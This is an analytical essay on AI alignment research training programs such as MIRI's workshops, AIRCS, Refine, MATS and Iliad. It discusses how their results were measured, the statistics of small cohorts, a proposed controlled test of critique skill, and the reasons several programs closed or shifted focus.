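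The course has 20 modules, which cover alignment in general, how neural networks learn, how to interpret them, the theory of agents, and what can be proved about safety. Iliad published the materials, including exercises with solutions. They are ambitious, with a single day on agent foundations that covers Löb's theorem, the Löbian obstacle, tiling agents, logical induction, updateless decision theory, and several other subjects. Researchers spent years on each of these, so a day is enough time to learn the results but too little to learn how they were reached.

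One passage in the materials says that any agent that reliably avoids being led through a series of losing trades must act as if it were maximizing something. Elliott Thornley had disputed this claim during the philosophy fellowship, and a reader complained that the materials didn't mention a post making the objection. A student with mathematical training could prove every theorem on the subject without asking whether a real agent has to satisfy the assumptions. Another module gives students a way to approach this question by exploring what happens when you drop some of the assumptions.

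Iliad reports that the April participants generally liked the course and would recommend it, but that the teaching was uneven and not everyone was convinced by the choice of topics. It gives no scores and doesn't say what participants went on to do. The Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* on mathematics for AI safety already lists the Iliad materials as suggested reading.

Iliad has grown much faster than AFFINE. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) scheduled four more Intensives in London and Berkeley between August and November, and a second Fellowship from September to December. Iliad (2026) then added three more Fellowship cohorts, starting in October, November and December. It said it did this because "timelines are short", meaning that very powerful AI may arrive soon, and because it had enough good applicants. The supply of good applicants is evidence of demand for the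 Fellowship, but Iliad hasn't reported what the first fellows achieved.

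## What the reported results can and cannot show

Most of the programs older than Iliad published results of some kind. Their organizers asked participants whether they were satisfied and how much they had learned, collected mentors' opinions, and counted papers, posts and hires. One organizer also counted new research agendas. A program can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. All five participants in Refine said they would highly recommend it, but Adam Shimi scored it 0 out of 5.

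The table shows the main kinds of result that organizers published.

| Program | Satisfaction | Self-rated learning | Mentors' ratings | Output | Hires | New agendas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI research workshops | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| MIRI Summer Fellows Program | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| AIRCS | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Refine | Yes | – | Informal | Yes | – | Yes |
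| PIBBSS | Mentors only | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Philosophy fellowship | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| MATS (all streams together) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| AFFINE | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Iliad Intensive | Yes, without scores | – | – | – | – | – |

### What the measures capture

Satisfaction scores are almost always high, so they are little help in telling a useful program from a pleasant one.

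Self-rated learning is closer to what matters, but beginners can't judge it well. After a week at Refine, Chin Ze Shen realized that he had missed the point of the alignment problem. Someone who realizes this might rate their understanding lower than before, even though it has improved.

Mentors know more, but their ratings are less detailed than they look. MATS asks mentors to score each fellow on skill in the field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS (2026) found that a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation in these scores, a pattern known as a halo effect. A mentor who likes a fellow's work tends to give high marks for everything. None of the four scores specifically measures how well a fellow chooses problems, and a halo effect would probably affect such a score too.

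The average rating also stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four cohorts in a row, even though MATS changed how it selected people. The fellows may have been equally good each time, or mentors may treat 7 as the normal score.

Papers and posts are easier for outsiders to check, but the totals depend on how long people have had to write. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 75% of respondents from one cohort had published something since the program, compared with 33% from a later one. These totals especially understate slow conceptual work. For example, a count of papers after three months would have missed Scott Garrabrant's solution to logical uncertainty.

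New agendas match Refine's goal best, but they are rare, and somebody has to decide what counts as new. At Refine, the person who ran the program made that decision.

### Hires and the difference between selection and teaching

A job offer is stronger evidence than a survey answer, because the employer risks money on its judgment. But the program may only have found someone who was already capable and introduced them to an employer.

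A program's effect on hiring is hardest to judge when the organizer is also the employer. MIRI (2019) wrote that its hires and job trials typically came from AIRCS workshops. Most new MIRI researchers would therefore have attended one even if the workshops taught nothing. Six of the 12 AIRCS graduates who had found safety jobs or internships by the end of 2019 were at MIRI.

In a broader count that year, CFAR listed 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended some kind of workshop, and CFAR believed that workshops had played a non-trivial causal role in at least 15 of the 66 careers.

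The figure of 38 out of 66 shows only that workshops were popular among alignment researchers. Some may already have been in the field when they attended. Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, for example, lists a 2017 workshop held specifically for MIRI researchers. The count also includes only people who succeeded, so it leaves out everyone who attended and did something else. According to the same timeline, CFAR had 909 workshop alumni by July 2017. Even if there had been no more after that, 38 would be about 4% of them. That share is much smaller than 38 out of 66, but it doesn't mean the workshops failed, since many people came to CFAR for other reasons.

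The figure of 15 is more relevant because it is an attempt to estimate the difference the workshops made compared with what people would have done without them. CFAR admitted that it had "limited ability to track the effects of our workshops", so the figure is an informed guess by an organization that was raising money at the time.

In the 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 said that greater research or technical skill had helped them, 30 named a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. (The written summary says that people named skill less often than connections, but the table shows the opposite.) So alumni think they learned something, but a résumé, a contact or a reference can get someone a job without making them a better researcher.

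### Longer-term data

The 2025 MATS alumni survey had 123 respondents from many cohorts. MATS warns that the alumni who responded were probably more engaged and successful than those who didn't, and treats the results as an upper bound. The employment figures are also hard to use because the table puts the share working at AI safety organizations at 83% to 100%, depending on the cohort, while the summary puts it at 50% to more than 80%.

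*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS and PIBBSS, instead of relying on survey answers. It found that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. The author called this figure preliminary and was looking for help measuring counterfactual effects.

Staying in AI safety is also a poor measure of success for a program that teaches theory. Thomas Kwa would count as a success by this measure, even though he left conceptual research to work on evaluating AI models. However, the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found three alumni working or interning on AI capabilities, presumably an outcome MATS did not want.

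The most helpful evidence would be a comparison with similar people who didn't attend. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* looked at 17 programs and found that none had published any comparison group or followed up with the applicants it rejected. When these programs discussed counterfactual effects, they relied on what participants told them.

The closest evidence on whether applicants improve is in MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* About 26% of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. They did better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them got through the early stages. But this may reflect who applies again as much as who improves. People who came close the first time are more likely to try again, and MATS didn't know what the others had done in the meantime.

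### How little a small cohort can show

Even a perfect measure wouldn't be very informative with so few participants. Suppose each person in a program like Refine has the same chance, p, of developing a new agenda. The probability that all five fail is

(1 − p)⁵.

If a program's success rate is 45%, the chance of a result like Refine's is about 5%. At the usual one-sided 95% confidence level, Refine's result therefore rules out only success rates above about 45%. Even an extraordinarily good program, one that succeeded with two people in five, could have a first cohort like Refine's.

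This calculation treats the five as independent, but they had the same mentor and came from similar communities. A single mistake could have affected all of them, so the result is even less informative about what another version of the program might achieve. Shimi had better reasons than the number for changing his mind, because he had watched the program and could say what went wrong.

A larger cohort helps less than one might expect. If the true success rate is 5%, a cohort of 20 will have no successes 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A cohort needs 59 participants to have a 95% chance of at least one success. To reliably tell a program with a 5% success rate from one with a 10% rate, you would need about 430 people in each.

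AIRCS had more participants, so it allows a rough estimate of a success rate. Rice and Naik's timeline lists eight workshops in 2018, and MIRI reported eight in 2019. Assuming 15 people at each workshop, there were about 240 places, and the 12 placements are about 5% of that. The estimate includes people from the last few workshops, who had hardly had time to change jobs.

For comparison, Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organizers commissioned, estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. The camp runs team projects lasting a few weeks. The two figures are similar, but getting a job or internship isn't the same as plausibly becoming a researcher, and neither figure is specific to conceptual work.

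### The defense from rare successes

Nate Soares thought one very talented new researcher was enough to make the 2015 Summer Fellows Program a success. Many people would defend these programs in a similar way, arguing that a few researchers produce most of the value in a field, so it doesn't matter much what happens to the typical participant.

A small share of participants probably produces most of the valuable work. If one participant in 20 produces 100 times as much valuable work as each of the others, that person accounts for about 84% of the cohort's total. An average satisfaction score would be almost useless for judging whether the program had found that person.

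Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, is a good example of a MATS success. MATS quotes Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, as saying that it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". As a founder, he is in a better position than most people to know this. But Apollo's work is mainly empirical, so its success is not evidence that a theory stream can teach theory.

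The defense can excuse almost any result. If successes are rare, an organizer can say that the next cohort may have one. When a success does come, it is hard to tell whether the program caused it, because exceptionally able people are the most likely to have succeeded anyway. Several programs may also claim credit for the same person. More than 10% of the fellows in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* went on to do another fellowship, and Garrabrant attended both a MIRI workshop and the Summer Fellows Program.

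The defense would be much stronger if organizers said in advance what would count as a large success and how often they expected one. If they expected one per 20 participants and had none after 60 participants and a few years, that would be real evidence that their estimate was too high. To his credit, Shimi did part of this by stating Refine's goal before it began.

### A better test

Organizers could learn more by measuring a skill that everyone has to some degree, instead of waiting for rare successes. Criticizing an unfamiliar proposal is a good candidate, since most of these programs try to teach it and people can do it in an hour or two. A test might work like this:

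1. Before the program, participants and applicants who narrowly missed a place each write critiques of three short alignment proposals they haven't seen before.
2. Afterward, both groups critique three new ones. Half of each group gets the two sets of proposals in the opposite order, in case one set is easier.
3. Experienced researchers rate all the critiques without knowing who wrote them or when.
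4. The organizers compare how much each group improved.

Suppose participants' average score rises from 0.40 to 0.55, while the near-miss applicants' average rises from 0.38 to 0.46. The participants improved by 0.15, but the near-miss applicants improved by 0.08 without the program, so the program's estimated effect is 0.07.

Cooper and colleagues already have a method for scoring critiques on how central the point is, how strongly it counts against the argument, whether it is correct and how clear it is, among other things. One of their examples is an argument for approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. The argument includes the claim that voters can be honest without having to think strategically. The critique is that someone who likes two candidates almost equally may still have to decide whether voting for both would hurt her favorite. Four raters scored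 this critique 0.96 or higher for correctness but only 0.27 to 0.35 overall, because it leaves most of the case for approval voting intact. The difference between a correct critique and a strong one is useful to test because beginners can often find a flaw without being able to tell how much it matters.

Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes. With 20 people in each group, there would be 240 critiques. At ten minutes per critique, two raters who each rated all of them would need about 80 hours in total. A program that pays 20 people for a whole summer could afford to pay for that.

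Raters can also agree reasonably well. Cooper and colleagues had four to six people rate a set of critiques independently and then discuss them for seven or eight hours, after which only three large disagreements remained. Most of the large disagreements had come from reading the texts differently, so the proposals in a test should state their conclusions clearly. In one case, raters closely agreed on how strong a critique was even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. Epoch AI reports an estimated ceiling of about 0.85 on the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts', because the experts' own ratings are noisy.

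Raters from different schools of alignment research might agree less than these raters did. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset has grown to 1,461 arguments, but one researcher rated nearly all of them, and the other raters are a small group who had worked with the same rubric. The same researchers found that an AI model gives fairly accurate ratings if it sees the rubric and some rated examples. This could make the test cheaper, though people should still check a sample.

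MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes an exercise in which 393 applicants for its empirical streams evaluated a hypothetical research direction. The 24 applicants MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the 64.4 for the highest-rated honest group, so any such test needs supervision. MATS could give successful applicants a second version of the test at the end of the summer to find out whether they had improved.

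The comparison group is the harder part. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* points out that rejection can discourage people so much that they leave the field. The program will look better than it is if discouraged applicants put less effort into the second test, and worse if they join a different program instead. Paying rejected applicants for both tests would help keep them involved.

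A lottery among borderline applicants would be better still, because only chance would separate the two groups. The people MATS admitted this way would probably be nearly as good as those it chooses now. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort, and called fine distinctions among the best applicants "largely guesswork". These figures cover only people MATS admitted, so they don't show that it could choose from all its applicants at random.

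One cohort still wouldn't be enough. With 20 people in each group, the test would reliably detect only a large effect, roughly enough to lift an average participant into the top fifth of the comparison group. Combining four cohorts would let it detect an effect half that size.

The test also leaves out finding a good problem or idea, which is the hardest part of conceptual research to teach. Judging that skill would be much more difficult. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten empirical safety researchers to rate AI-written research proposals. When two researchers' ratings were compared, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. After the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement rose to 68%, but only for judgments they felt strongly confident about. A program like Refine, which spent ten weeks criticizing ideas, might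 do very well on a test of critiques and still produce no new agendas.

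## Why programs closed or changed direction

No organizer had results from a test like this when deciding whether to run a program again. Most of the reasons they gave were not about teaching, and for several programs no reason is known.

| Program | Last known run | Reason organizers gave | What is only inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI research workshops | July 2018 | None known | MIRI's newest research was private, and it had begun recruiting engineers |
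| MIRI Summer Fellows Program | August 2019 | None known | The pandemic prevented a 2020 program, and MIRI later recruited less |
| AIRCS | Early 2020 | MIRI gave up the research it was hiring for; the pandemic | Burnout at CFAR made a restart harder |
| Refine | October 2022 | The effort required, other programs, Shimi's own research, doubts about the goal | His own research probably mattered most |
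| Philosophy fellowship | 2023 | None known | The Center for AI Safety may have planned only one |

### Refine: an organizer with other work to do

Adam Shimi scored Refine 0 out of 5 but didn't conclude that its goal was impossible. In *What I Learned Running Refine*, he wrote that a proper attempt would take more effort. He didn't think he was the right person to make that attempt, because he considered himself worse at the job than almost every other organizer he knew. He mainly had his own ideas to offer, and he could share those without running an incubator.

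He also had research to return to at Conjecture, where his team was studying why alignment is hard and how to deal with the difficulties. He thought this work was more fundamental and more neglected than training people. He accepted that leaving the hard questions to the next generation could make sense if there were plenty of time, or for someone with no ideas about how to answer them, but he believed he had a plan.

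His remaining reason was that other programs seemed to be meeting the need. When he conceived Refine, people outside America had no in-person program to join, and no program spent much time on conceptual alignment. By November 2022, he thought MATS and PIBBSS were fixing this. He had also discussed his ideas with the MATS organizers and expected them to use some of his material on how messy scientific progress has usually been.

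A reader pointed out that MATS was a very different program, which didn't emphasize new agendas and recruited almost entirely from the usual communities. Shimi agreed that MATS probably wouldn't reach people with very different backgrounds, but thought PIBBSS might.

Shimi's confidence in MATS turned out to be misplaced, because by the following summer a much smaller share of its mentors were theorists. He couldn't have known this, and he might have stopped anyway because he preferred to do his own research.

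### AIRCS and the research it recruited for

A change in MIRI's research did much to shape AIRCS. According to Nate Soares's *2018 Update*, MIRI had previously known how to speed up its work only with unusual mathematicians whose taste in problems very closely matched its own. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align than today's neural networks. This work involved writing software to test ideas, much of it in the functional language Haskell, so MIRI could use good engineers from many backgrounds. That helps explain why AIRCS invited functional programmers.

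The same change may explain why the research workshops stopped. The last one took place five months after AIRCS began, when MIRI was becoming more secretive about its new research. Outsiders couldn't spend a three-day workshop on problems that MIRI wouldn't describe to them. But MIRI kept publishing work on agent foundations, so it could have held workshops on that.

Soares wrote in 2018 that he and his colleagues didn't expect the new research to end soon. In December 2019, MIRI still planned to expand. It expected to run ten AIRCS workshops in 2020, up from eight, and to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021. It was also considering a shorter Summer Fellows Program.

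The pandemic ended those plans. AIRCS guests flew in from all over the world and usually shared bedrooms, so the workshops could hardly continue. The last ones were in early 2020.

That December, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Soares said that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the problem was that they thought the field had a deadline and the research was moving too slowly to meet it. Some of the staff left MIRI.

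The pandemic may have sped up this decision. Many of MIRI's researchers spent 2020 living and working together in quieter places, and MIRI found that they got feedback sooner and changed course more often. The biggest of these changes was to move away from this research.

MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year, so a lack of money wasn't the problem. It skipped its usual winter fundraiser because it wanted firmer plans before asking for more.

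After its research programs ended, MIRI had little reason to support AIRCS. It had paid the workshops' direct expenses and lent researchers to help run them. In 2021, when vaccines were available, CFAR thought AIRCS hadn't resumed mainly because those programs had ended. CFAR would still have liked to run something similar if another group helped with the costs.

The pandemic explains why AIRCS stopped, but the failed research better explains why it never came back. CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* (2025) describes that month's general reasoning workshop as the first since 2022, so CFAR was able to hold workshops again by 2022. Yet in 2023 MIRI still had no active plans for AIRCS.

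The failed research explains less about the Summer Fellows Program, because that program was aimed at mathematicians, and they could have worked on agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support after 2020. The 2020 update doesn't mention the program.

### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and during 2023 it decided that the most promising one was political. MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. By the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI was calling broad public communication and policy change its new top priority.

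MIRI had become more pessimistic about research because it thought the field had made very little progress compared with what was needed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected. At the same time, politicians and the public were taking warnings about extinction more seriously. The majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking the guests, including MIRI's chief executive, how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

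All this happened at least three years after the last AIRCS workshop, so it can't have caused the closure, but it made a revival much less likely. Soares and Yudkowsky now believed that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to find ways of enhancing human intelligence first and then have smarter people work on alignment, which gave them little reason to train beginners.

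One MIRI staff member added a dissent to the announcement, arguing that MIRI had more to offer through research in the longer run and should do more experimental work.

The new strategy led MIRI to close a research team. In mid-2024 MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations group would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers, while Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team. Demski had by then been out of a job for over a month and had spent much of the year dealing with the decision and then looking for work. A newcomer without Demski's record could expect a harder time finding funding.

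MIRI's pessimism may also have discouraged newcomers directly. One reader of the January announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. Another commentator later wrote that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed.

This is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured it. It would also have been partly a misunderstanding, because the project that failed in 2020 was the engineering-heavy one, and MIRI went on supporting agent foundations for more than three years. Any effect wasn't overwhelming, since AFFINE and Iliad both began teaching theory after MIRI had given up its agent foundations team.

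### Burnout and second thoughts at CFAR

CFAR was struggling before the pandemic. In December 2019, it reported that five of the 13 long-term employees who had left since it began did so largely because of burnout, which is a lot for a small organization.

Staff typically spent about a third of their working days at workshops, where they worked for nearly all their waking hours and sometimes stayed up late to deal with a sudden problem. This left them little time to get better at their jobs. When a reader suggested hiring more people to handle logistics, a former employee who had also left fairly burnt out replied that this had little to do with the problem.

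AIRCS used about a third of staff time. Together with the Summer Fellows Program, it made up about half of CFAR's workshop output over two years. CFAR had enough money for about 12 months, but its long-term funding was uncertain, which made planning difficult and took up time. It was considering working in three-month stretches with a month off after each.

Burnout may have contributed to the end of AIRCS, because tired staff are less likely to restart a demanding program after a long break, particularly when their partner has lost interest. But CFAR didn't say that burnout ended the program, and in 2019 it was still planning a similar mix of workshops for 2020.

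Anna Salamon also changed her mind in 2020, coming to distrust efforts to get large numbers of people to adopt the same account of things. She thought her work for CFAR and her recruiting for MIRI had involved too much of this. She explained the change in September 2025, when she announced new workshops after what CFAR called "about five years of hibernation".

She has since adopted a rule that CFAR shouldn't depend on people making large sacrifices for benefits they can't observe. Many of its staff once worked more than 60 hours a week, partly because they believed it would help with AI risk. Under the rule, staff and guests should be able to tell fairly soon whether their involvement is good for them.

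This is a reasonable way to protect people, but a program like AIRCS would be hard to run on that basis. Someone who leaves a good job to work on alignment theory may not find out for years, if ever, whether it was worthwhile.

CFAR no longer tries to recruit people for AI safety. Its instructors all work very part-time. Salamon thinks this is healthier and makes it easier for them to consider closing the organization. Yudkowsky had recommended part-time teaching long before, but she hadn't believed him. If the new approach can't pay for itself, she plans to shut CFAR down rather than go back to the old one.

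Duncan Sabien, who worked there until 2019, advised people not to attend the new workshops. He wrote that some staff at earlier workshops had put their own aims ahead of participants' interests, though he thought at least 95% of participants had no such problem. Salamon had similar but milder regrets about paying most attention to potential safety researchers and donors. She said the November 2025 workshop had avoided this.

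### Rewards for visible results

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), John Wentworth offered a more general explanation. He argued that most of the field works on problems because they are easy, like a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who join a program such as MATS. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge. She learns why the problem is so hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to another field. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other and produces some small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him.

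Over time this can shift a whole field toward easy problems, even if nobody believes they matter more. Suppose 50 newcomers work on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. After a year, 20% of the first group and 80% of the second have results, and only those people continue. That leaves 10 people on hard problems and 40 on easy ones. After another year at the same rates, 2 and 32 remain, so the share working on hard problems has fallen from half to about 6%.

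Wentworth also thought that when newcomers first see the real difficulty, they can't find anywhere to start, so they turn back to something easier and make up a justification afterward. They might say that the simpler version is still useful, or that future AI systems will solve the rest.

The post drew strong criticism. One reviewer thought much of what Wentworth condemned was a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. Another complaint was that he had misjudged the technical background of MATS scholars. Critics also noted that the field, including agent foundations, was still growing. Another reviewer found his account of newcomers insightful but thought people could do excellent work by following their curiosity, without always aiming at the whole problem.

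Wentworth linked to earlier posts to support his claim that most of the field was working on the wrong problems, rather than trying to prove it. His account of the selection effect is useful even if that claim was wrong because, as he acknowledged, selection would favor easy problems whether or not they were the right ones to work on.

Pressure from funders explains some changes of direction well. PIBBSS moved toward experiments on current models, and Kidd admitted that funders' preferences affected which mentors MATS chose. But it explains the closures poorly. Refine had a funder and had produced about 25 posts in three months, and there is no sign that anyone refused to pay for a second cohort. MIRI had plenty of money and was willing to spend years on research that outsiders couldn't see.

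MIRI worked on a very hard problem, decided it wasn't making progress, and stopped. AIRCS stopped with it. This could have happened even if funders had no preference for easier work.

### Employers and conceptual researchers

Programs might also close because employers don't want to hire the people they train. In early 2024 MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organizations and funders, and divided researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Amplifiers are good at managing and communicating. Connectors link theory with experiments, and Kidd thought the field had too few of them.

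Most organizations wanted Iterators, and few wanted Connectors. According to one of the report's authors, many interviewees said they could use 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. Connectors would be about 2% or 3% of that total.

This makes sense for a small organization, which usually starts with one founder's idea and then needs people to carry it out. Funders of independent researchers also preferred proposals in a few established areas to many speculative new agendas. Academics valued Connectors somewhat more. When MATS asked one interviewee whether their organization could use another person with big ideas, the interviewee said that plenty of people had ideas but the ideas often weren't very good.

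Purely theoretical researchers probably have even fewer options, since most Connectors can also run experiments. MATS believed there were few opportunities for theorists whose work didn't assume today's methods.

These interviews probably underestimate how useful Connectors are. One reader compared the interview question to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. People with new agendas often create their own jobs, as Tamsin Leake did with Orthogonal and Adam Shai did with Simplex. An employer who doesn't need a second founder may still benefit if the field has more founders.

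MATS decided to favor Iterators because they are easier to identify, train and place. It also warned against judging Connectors by what they produce in a few months, and said the program should be more like a residency than a boot camp for them. The decision fits the small share of theorists among MATS's mentors, but that share had already fallen by the summer of 2023, before the interviews, so the interviews may have confirmed a choice MATS had already made.

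AIRCS lost its main employer, MIRI, but MIRI had mostly wanted programmers for an engineering-heavy project. A lack of demand for theorists therefore doesn't explain why AIRCS closed. Shimi also didn't mention jobs among his reasons for ending Refine.

Employers' preferences may be changing. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 more people and found that technical organizations still wanted Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. Interviewees also said that three-month fellowships were often too short to show who can work independently and who does well only with close supervision.

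If they are right, programs that teach people to frame problems should find it easier to place their graduates. AFFINE makes a similar prediction, but neither prediction guarantees jobs. When a reader asked whether the predictions in the 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked.

### Scarce time and short deadlines

The people best able to teach conceptual research are usually doing it themselves, and running a program takes time away from their research. This explanation fits Refine's closure best, and it fits AIRCS to some extent because MIRI had to lend its own researchers. CFAR's instructors, by contrast, taught for a living, and too many of them burned out.

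Training researchers seems even less worthwhile to people who expect powerful AI soon. If the important decisions will come in three years, a program that takes five years to produce a good researcher will produce them too late. Soares gave up on MIRI's research partly because he thought time was short, and Shimi used a similar argument against training the next generation.

Iliad drew the opposite conclusion in 2026 and treated short timelines as a reason to add Fellowship cohorts. Which conclusion is right depends on how long training takes and what else the organizers could be doing. Iliad mostly recruits people who already know a lot of mathematics, so it can hope for results sooner than Refine could. Shimi also believed he had a promising research plan of his own, so he would have given up more by running another program.

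### Whether anyone closed a program because teaching had failed

No program is known to have closed because teaching had been shown not to work. Refine comes closest, because Shimi admitted that it had missed its goal, but he blamed how he had recruited and taught people rather than the idea of teaching them.

Salamon, who spent eight years on CFAR, wrote in *Comment reply* that it had made less progress than one might have hoped toward an art of rationality that helps people with difficult problems such as AI risk. Her main guess was that CFAR had run into the same obstacles as many other attempts at self-improvement. She still thought the workshops were worth reviving in a different form.

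Wentworth had once estimated that he could train good researchers in about a year, but by the end of 2024 he had concluded from his own attempts that there is no substitute for years of technical study. He recommended recruiting people with roughly the ability and knowledge of someone with a physics PhD, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He also wanted them to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, and gave Iliad's conference as an early example.

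His conclusion is mainly about the knowledge people need before they can start, which a short program can't supply. PIBBSS similarly began choosing fellows with more research experience. Soares is a partial counterexample because he prepared for his first workshop in eighteen weeks, but he was an unusually determined student.
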